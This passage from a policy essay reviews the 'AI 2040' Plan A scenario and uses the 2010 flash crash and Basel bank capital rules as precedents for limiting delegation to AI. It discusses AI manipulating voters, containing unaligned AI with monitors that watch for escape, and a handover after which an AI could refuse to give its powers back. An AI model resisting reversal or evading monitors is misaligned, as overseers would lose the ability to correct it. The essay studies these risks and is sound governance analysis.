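This might help people keep control, because a government can't correct an automated economy if it doesn't know how companies reach their decisions. The essay's author sees it as a tool for repression, and notes that little would stop a government from dropping the promises. One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be even worse on most other paths, and that the plan would still work if far more of the computing were private. A government that chose more privacy would need another way to see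 how much companies had delegated to AI. For example, it could require companies to report this, without reading their messages.

AI 2040 relies heavily on advice from AI to guide government decisions. In the scenario, today's forecasting tools grow into a wide range of trusted advisers that voters, politicians and journalists use to judge policies. Alexander concedes that this is the scenario's "excuse" for the political will the story requires. Duvenaud also placed his greatest hope in honest advice, but thought it might not be enough.

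Kokotajlo points out that people would still think at normal speed while AI thinks 100 times faster. He expects society to change at a pace in between, with AI assistants helping people follow events. Voters would often have to trust their assistants' accounts of what was happening, so the assistants' honesty would matter a great deal.

AI assistants that can inform voters can also manipulate them. AI 2040 proposes a heavy tax on AI persuasion, though its authors don't love this solution and want someone to work out a better one. Reliable lie detectors for both AI and people, which the scenario includes, might help. McCluskey puts the chance that they arrive in time at about 70%. He also worries about AI that mistakenly believes it is aligned, which a lie detector would not catch.

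Voters keep their formal power throughout the scenario and use it to obtain the dividend. But they would come to live on government payments just as the state stopped needing their work, which is the loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* is more hopeful, arguing that essentially every developed country already supports many people whose labour it does not value highly, especially the elderly, and that nothing rules out doing so indefinitely. At present, though, those countries also have large working populations that pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves, whereas in Plan A almost everyone would depend on the state as pensioners do now.

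### The handover in 2040

At the end of the scenario, if researchers are very certain that AI is aligned, governments deliberately give it control of what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. Elected leaders still make policy, but if one of them attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles would refuse.

Companies would have delegated decisions to AI long before that. From the early 2030s they use AI that nobody has shown to be aligned. "AI 2040" argues that this AI would be safe mainly because it is contained. It runs in guarded data centres with slow outside connections, where other companies' AIs watch for suspicious behaviour and alert people. These measures could stop a system from escaping, but they seem less likely to catch one that makes thousands of individually reasonable business decisions that together produce an outcome nobody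 wanted.

By the end of the decade, each country or company has given its AI its own values, and the AIs settle conflicts by what Alexander calls "incomprehensible economic bargaining". Critch's automated companies also made deals that people couldn't follow. AI 2040 is more hopeful because people in its scenario have spent years learning to align AI before relying on such deals. If that work succeeded, each AI might bargain faithfully for the people it represents, but those people would still have no direct way to check the result.

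People could still direct an AI after a handover if they could reverse it. But an AI that is allowed to refuse a president's orders could also refuse an order to give its powers back. A well-aligned AI would presumably give them back if the public clearly wanted it to, but the public would have to trust the AI to recognise what they wanted.

McCluskey notes that the authors seem careful not to call the handover wise. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan, would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too. Alexander explains that the quick start on superintelligence after 2040 only serves the story. If the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he thinks people should wait.

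### The authors' odds

AI 2040 puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if governments adopt such a plan, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he describes as "playing Russian roulette with everyone". These estimates imply a 4–17% chance that they do so and avoid catastrophe. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A.

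Kokotajlo recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. Overall, he thinks people will not solve alignment in time. The 15% figure covers catastrophe in general, so we can't infer from it how much of the risk he attributes to the economy.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the plan would work as written, because researchers working with AI would probably settle on wrong answers about alignment. He still calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. Trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down instead.

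Ngo's main criticism, in an essay called *Selective Optimism*, is that readers can't easily tell which parts of the story are goals and which are there for realism. In their response to Krier, the authors admit they wish they had done better on this, and say the problem comes with the format. They wrote a supplement on their assumptions to help. They also argue that most AI policy papers have the worse fault of avoiding any real claims about the future.

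In AI 2040, voters listen to good advice, and governments keep control of an economy that outgrows them many times over. Whether this is a forecast or a hope matters for the economic argument. If it is a forecast, it is evidence of what some careful forecasters think an agreement on AI racing could achieve. If it is a hope, AI 2040 mainly forecasts that companies automate almost everything, and it assumes that people stay in charge.

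### Destroying the economy to enforce the deal

Davidson's criticism concerns what happens if the deal breaks down. The deal holds back software from about 2030, but computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI 2040 estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. A runaway improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take two weeks in 2033, and could take 14 hours in 2040.

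A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research can't go that fast, because extra chips don't shorten an experiment that takes a week to produce a result. McCluskey also questions how much speed matters, since researchers would know more about alignment by the time an explosion began.

AI 2040 proposes deterring cheating by threatening to destroy the cheater's data centres. Davidson doubts that governments would detect cheating fast enough, or destroy the sites before the cheater could defend them. He doubts even more that they would choose to destroy them. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding, governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

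We would expect this dependence from the economic argument. Unlike the officials in Critch's stories, governments under Plan A can shut down an automated economy, but doing so would cause more harm each year as people come to rely on that economy for nearly everything. Threatening a shutdown that would ruin both countries might deter cheating, but it would be useless for correcting an economy that was slowly drifting away from what people want.

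Davidson suggests that governments could make the threat more credible by letting highly reliable AI bomb the data centres without human approval if it detects a violation. That could prevent hesitation, but it closely resembles Critch's flash war, in which a false alarm sets off automatic retaliation. It would also go against the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November.

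Davidson would rather start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly, because governments can allow more chips later but would find it very hard to give them up. This might also slow delegation more than Plan A does, since a shortage of computing power would limit how much work AI could take over. But he isn't sure which approach is safer, because larger models that reason in readable language may be easier to align than small, efficient ones that don't.

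### Settling disagreements

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan tells countries how to watch and punish each other but not how to settle a dispute. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let AI learn on the job from small amounts of data. Regulators judge a model's safety by studying it before release, but this model could change afterwards. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

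A ban of this kind would slow delegation to AI as well as the race, because an agent that could learn one company's habits and exceptions would be much better at replacing its managers. The racing agreement can therefore protect some human jobs as a side effect, but only when a useful ability also looks dangerous to regulators.

The essay predicts that governments will want clear procedures before they let a rival cripple their economies. A country might also use that power for its own advantage. For example, if China relied less on chips than the United States did, it could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres.

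A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose, and that even a loose arrangement would be much better than none. They would welcome a better design. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the US–Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials were in constant contact although neither side fully trusted the other. He imagines hundreds of people from each government working together this way.

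The same essay questions whether China would want the deal. The United States has only a modest lead in AI, and China leads in robots, batteries and many other industries, so its leaders may not fear falling behind. Plan A's author agreed that this would weaken China's motive but said it would give the United States more reason to want a deal.

Rules about companies would depend on the same bargaining. If the US wanted to require human approval for every large loan and China didn't, the two presidents would have to settle that, and neither could point to an urgent danger.

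## Trading halts and bank capital rules as precedents

Governments have already tried to restrain competing firms in finance, where companies automated early and can easily move business abroad. After trading programs drove American share prices down within minutes in 2010, exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Since 1988, bank supervisors from different countries have agreed on how much capital banks must have, partly so that no country gives its banks an advantage by letting them take bigger risks. A rule on delegation to AI would have to deal with both sudden failures among automated systems, as the pauses do, and regulatory competition, as the capital rules do.

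### The crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the flash crash almost second by second. Its summary, which appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), begins with a market already strained by worries about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-Mini futures, which track the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

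At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It left the selling to a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the program finished in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had used both human traders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

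High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much, bought many of the first contracts. They soon held about 3,300, close to the most they normally keep, so they started selling too. With few other buyers, they traded the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

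The fund's program responded only to volume, so this trading made it sell faster. For every 1,000 contracts that changed hands in one minute, it was set to sell 90 in the next, even if the same few firms had just traded them among themselves. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

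A second crisis then hit individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to trade had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible, but so many firms withdrew at once that the only quotes left for some orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, more than 20,000 of them.

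Every program in this account did roughly what its owner had set it to do, but no owner wanted the result. This makes it a much more serious example than the two Amazon booksellers. One careless instruction was partly responsible, since a program with a minimum price would have stopped selling as the market fell. Still, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

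### Fast traders who behaved normally

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-Mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. It found that the second-to-second relationship between fast traders' holdings and prices stayed the same when prices collapsed, while the relationship for slower intermediaries changed. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund's order, so they could not have absorbed it for long.

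In a 2014 draft of the same study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by completing their trades before everyone else. An inspector who watched them on the three calmer days would have seen the same behaviour that worsened the crash on the fourth. Testing each company's AI separately could miss this kind of danger, as it could have missed the high prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

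Even with complete records, analysts disagreed about what had happened. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its orders were of this type.

### Automatic pauses since 2010

Within weeks, exchanges began pausing trading for five minutes in any large company's shares if the price had moved 10% in five minutes. The SEC approved a more elaborate replacement as a trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to buy or sell stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

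The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 of these pauses in 2025, about 43 a day, up from 8,787 in 2024. Prices reached the edge of a band about nine times for every pause, so most of these episodes ended within 15 seconds. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands, but its members, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, run the system they were assessing.

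The pauses took several years to get right. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that E-Mini futures had already hit their 5% daily limit before share trading began that morning. Safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange then delayed the opening of many shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, plunged while nearly half of the shares they held were not trading. The delays thus helped to set off 1,278 more halts as the funds' prices fell.

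The exchanges later changed how they set a share's first reference price of the day when nobody trades it in the opening auction. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that the number of pauses fell by more than 75% after the change.

Exchanges also have rules for stopping the whole market. These date from 1988, but the 2010 crash did not trigger them. Under the current version, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the market reached the 7% threshold on four days, once within a second of opening.

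*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that these halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. The exchanges again wrote it, with advice from large trading firms. An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, but that investors bought more of the worst-hit shares and the halts helped to stabilise the market overall. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold, perhaps because traders rushed to sell before a halt.

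A trading halt can give people time but cannot remove the reason for a fall. The bad news on 16 March 2020 was real, so after trading halted at a 7% loss, the market reopened lower and finished the day down 12%.

### Why an economy would be harder to pause

All E-Mini trading takes place on one exchange, so the exchange's computers could halt it for everyone at once. They also had a clear signal to act on, because prices are public and change by the second. An economy of automated companies has no single place that all its decisions pass through, and no single number that would show people were losing control of it.

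Stopping a market briefly also does little harm. Investors still own their shares, and an exchange can cancel a bad trade later. Hospitals, power grids and food suppliers cannot all stop at once while people work out what went wrong. People could not easily take over the work from AI systems either. Even in 2010, some trading firms that went back to manual trading could keep up with only some of their usual securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

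Regulators could still halt part of the economy. During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. Similarly, a regulator might stop companies' purchasing agents from signing new contracts while existing deliveries continued. It would have to stop all the agents at the same time, because the firms that paused separately in 2010 made the second crisis worse.

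A limit modeled on price bands could miss gradual disempowerment, because the bands move with the price. A share that lost 1% every five minutes would never get near the edge of a 5% band, yet it would lose more than half its value in a normal trading day without a pause. Market-wide halts would catch a fall like this across the whole market because they compare prices with the previous day's close, but that baseline resets each day. A limit on delegation would need a baseline that stayed fixed for years, such as the share of large loans that people approved in 2026.

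### The 1988 accord on bank capital

A bank's capital is mostly the money its shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, but capital requirements limit how much a bank can lend. A bank with $8 million of capital can lend $100 million under an 8% requirement, but only $80 million under a 10% one. A country that demands more capital therefore makes its banks safer but puts them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

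Japanese banks made more than a third of international loans at their peak in the 1980s, helped by cheaper funding. Regulators elsewhere wanted their own banks to be stable, but also to keep their customers. The Basle Committee's *Proposals for International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Standards* (1987) therefore described common standards as a way both to strengthen banks and to remove "an important source of competitive inequality". The committee brought together central banks and supervisors from 12 countries, including the United States, Japan, Britain and West Germany.

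Its final text was the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called the Basel accord. It required internationally active banks to have capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Each type of asset had a weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%, depending on how likely the borrower was to default. For example, $100 million of loans with a weight of 100% required $8 million of capital, while the same amount weighted at 20% required $1.6 million.

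Supervisors also compromised on what counted as capital. At least half of it had to be shareholders' money and published reserves, but each country could decide which other items to allow. One member maintained that no other items should count and said it would keep pressing for a stricter definition.

National supervisors wrote the accord's standard into their own rules and enforced it. The accord was not a treaty and the committee could not fine anyone, but by 2004 nearly every country with active international banks had introduced the framework, according to domain-b's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision news* (2004). China joined the committee in 2009. The United States and China therefore already help set a common rule for competing companies in an industry where both have large commercial interests.

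### Banks that measured their own risks

The 1988 weights were crude. A loan to a strong company and a loan to a weak one could require the same capital, so banks had a reason to make the riskier loan and charge more interest. In the next version, Basel II, the committee let large banks estimate many of the risks with their own models if their supervisors approved.

This made the measure more precise but gave banks a reason to underestimate their risk. Suppose a bank has $100 million of company loans with a standard weight of 100%, so it needs $8 million of capital. If its own model produces a weight of 50%, it needs only $4 million and can lend twice as much with the same capital. A bank with a more cautious model would lose business to it. Supervisors could reject a model, but banks knew their loans much better than supervisors did.

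Jeric recounts in *Managing risks, preventing crises* that in 2008 Mario Draghi, who later led the European Central Bank, called Basel II's shortcomings "one of the major factors of the crisis". The banks' models cannot explain the whole failure, because Draghi's criticism covered more than the models and most American banks were still following the older rules when the crisis began.

Regulators have since reduced the role of banks' own models. Under a revision the committee completed in 2017, a bank cannot use its models to bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. If the bank in the example had no other assets, it would need at least $5.8 million in capital.

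A rule on AI delegation could fail in the same way if companies assessed themselves. A retailer might classify its AI's choice of suppliers as low-risk and therefore exempt from human approval. Its rivals would then have a reason to do the same, and a regulator would struggle to prove any of them wrong.

### A shared problem or American power

The committee presented the accord as good for every member, because a more stable banking system would protect them all and none would lose business by being careful. The two wholesalers' governments were in a similar position, because both companies earned more when both governments imposed the fine.

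Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject this account. They argue that American politicians proposed international rules to solve a problem at home, and that the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. In their view, the accord offered no joint gains, and other countries agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to remove the option of keeping the existing arrangement. In January 1987, the United States and Britain had announced a common capital standard, which foreign banks might have to meet to do business in New York and London.

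Both accounts could be partly right. The United States may have wanted to weaken Japanese banks, and the rule it chose may still have made banking safer. Other countries' adoption of the accord does not settle the question, because they could have adopted it for their own protection or because they feared exclusion. Later negotiations also produced winners and losers within countries. *Distributional Consequences* (Lall, 2014) describes intense battles among large international banks, smaller regional lenders and banks in emerging markets over Basel II and its successor, Basel III.

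The dispute affects what we should expect from an agreement on AI. If the accord solved a shared problem, the United States and China might adopt a similar rule once both understood the danger. If it depended on American power, they would be less likely to, because neither can easily shut the other out the way the United States threatened to shut out Japanese banks. They could still jointly pressure smaller countries, as Shulman suggested in his reply to Critch.

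### Delays to the latest rules

Nine years after the 2017 revision, major economies are still implementing it. American regulators first proposed their version in July 2023 and issued new proposals on 19 March 2026. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) notes that the new proposals rescinded the earlier ones.

The 2023 plan would have applied the stricter approach to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets, while the new plan requires it mainly for the largest and most international banks. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* reports that regulators wanted to support lending to households and businesses and give banks less reason to let these activities "migrate outside of the regulated banking sector". A companion article on Mondaq describes a shift from banks' internal models towards more standardised calculations, so the US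 requirements are becoming harder to game even as the stricter approach covers fewer banks.

The European Union applied most of the revision in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks until 2027, so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage against American ones. Britain also postponed its version until 2027, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do. These allies have set such rules together for nearly 40 years, yet each still hesitated to go first. In the Production Web story, countries loosen their rules to attract companies, whereas these governments could protect their banks by delaying new rules, without abolishing any.

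### What a rule on AI delegation would need

Regulators would first need something to measure. Exchanges can read prices directly, and banks already record their capital and loans, but few companies record which decisions a person really made. Regulators could apply the Basel weights to decisions. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions a week, of which 9,000 are trivial and weighted at zero, 900 are routine loans weighted at 20%, and 100 are major decisions weighted at 100%. The weighted total is 280. If people had to review half of this weighted total, the bank could comply with the fewest reviews by checking all 100 major decisions and 200 of the loans.

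The regulator would have to set the weights. If the bank could give routine loans a weight of zero, the total would drop to 100, and the bank could comply by reviewing 50 major decisions and none of the routine loans.

A measure like this would also overlook how companies depend on one another. In 1988, the Basel Committee recognised that trouble could spread quickly between banks that held each other's capital. Most members still opposed a general rule against counting such holdings, because they thought it might hold back useful changes in banking. Regulators who tried to limit how far companies' AI systems rely on each other might meet the same reluctance.

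Inspectors would need access to companies' records and staff. The two US regulators could reconstruct the 2010 crash because the exchange had recorded every trade and the account behind it, and even then it took them nearly five months. To prove that a reviewer's approval was real, a record of AI decisions would have to include what the reviewer saw, how long they spent and how often they disagreed with the AI. National inspectors could check these records, as bank supervisors check banks, if other governments trusted the inspectors.

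Penalties would have to outweigh what a company gains by cheating. A fine of 25 deterred the two wholesalers only if the chance of detection was above 80%. Bank supervisors can also stop a bank from paying dividends or take away its licence. If a similar penalty cost a wholesaler 200, a detection rate just over 10% would be enough to deter it. But governments rescued large banks in 2008, and a government may likewise not dare to close a company that supplies much of its country's food or electricity.

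The rule would also need to keep business from moving elsewhere. In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Matschke uses a model to show why small countries may stay out of a shared financial rule. In the model, the benefit of regulation may not cover its cost to a small country if few others join. Several small countries may then stay out because the rest do, so bringing them in together could help.

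Access to large markets gives them another reason to join. A wholesaler that wanted American or Chinese customers would have to follow the rule wherever its AI ran. A limit on machines, such as AI 2040's robot cap, would not have this effect. The American bank proposals also show that business can escape a rule without leaving the country. If a delegation rule covered only large companies, they could hire small contractors to run the AI for them.

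*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar scheme based on another financial body, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. An international organisation would certify countries' oversight of AI rather than inspect companies itself. Members could then refuse goods made with AI in uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialised chips. The proposal covers AI safety in general, so members would have to add a standard for human approval. They would also need to trace decisions through long supply chains, because a product from a certified country might contain parts that an automated company elsewhere had designed, priced and ordered.
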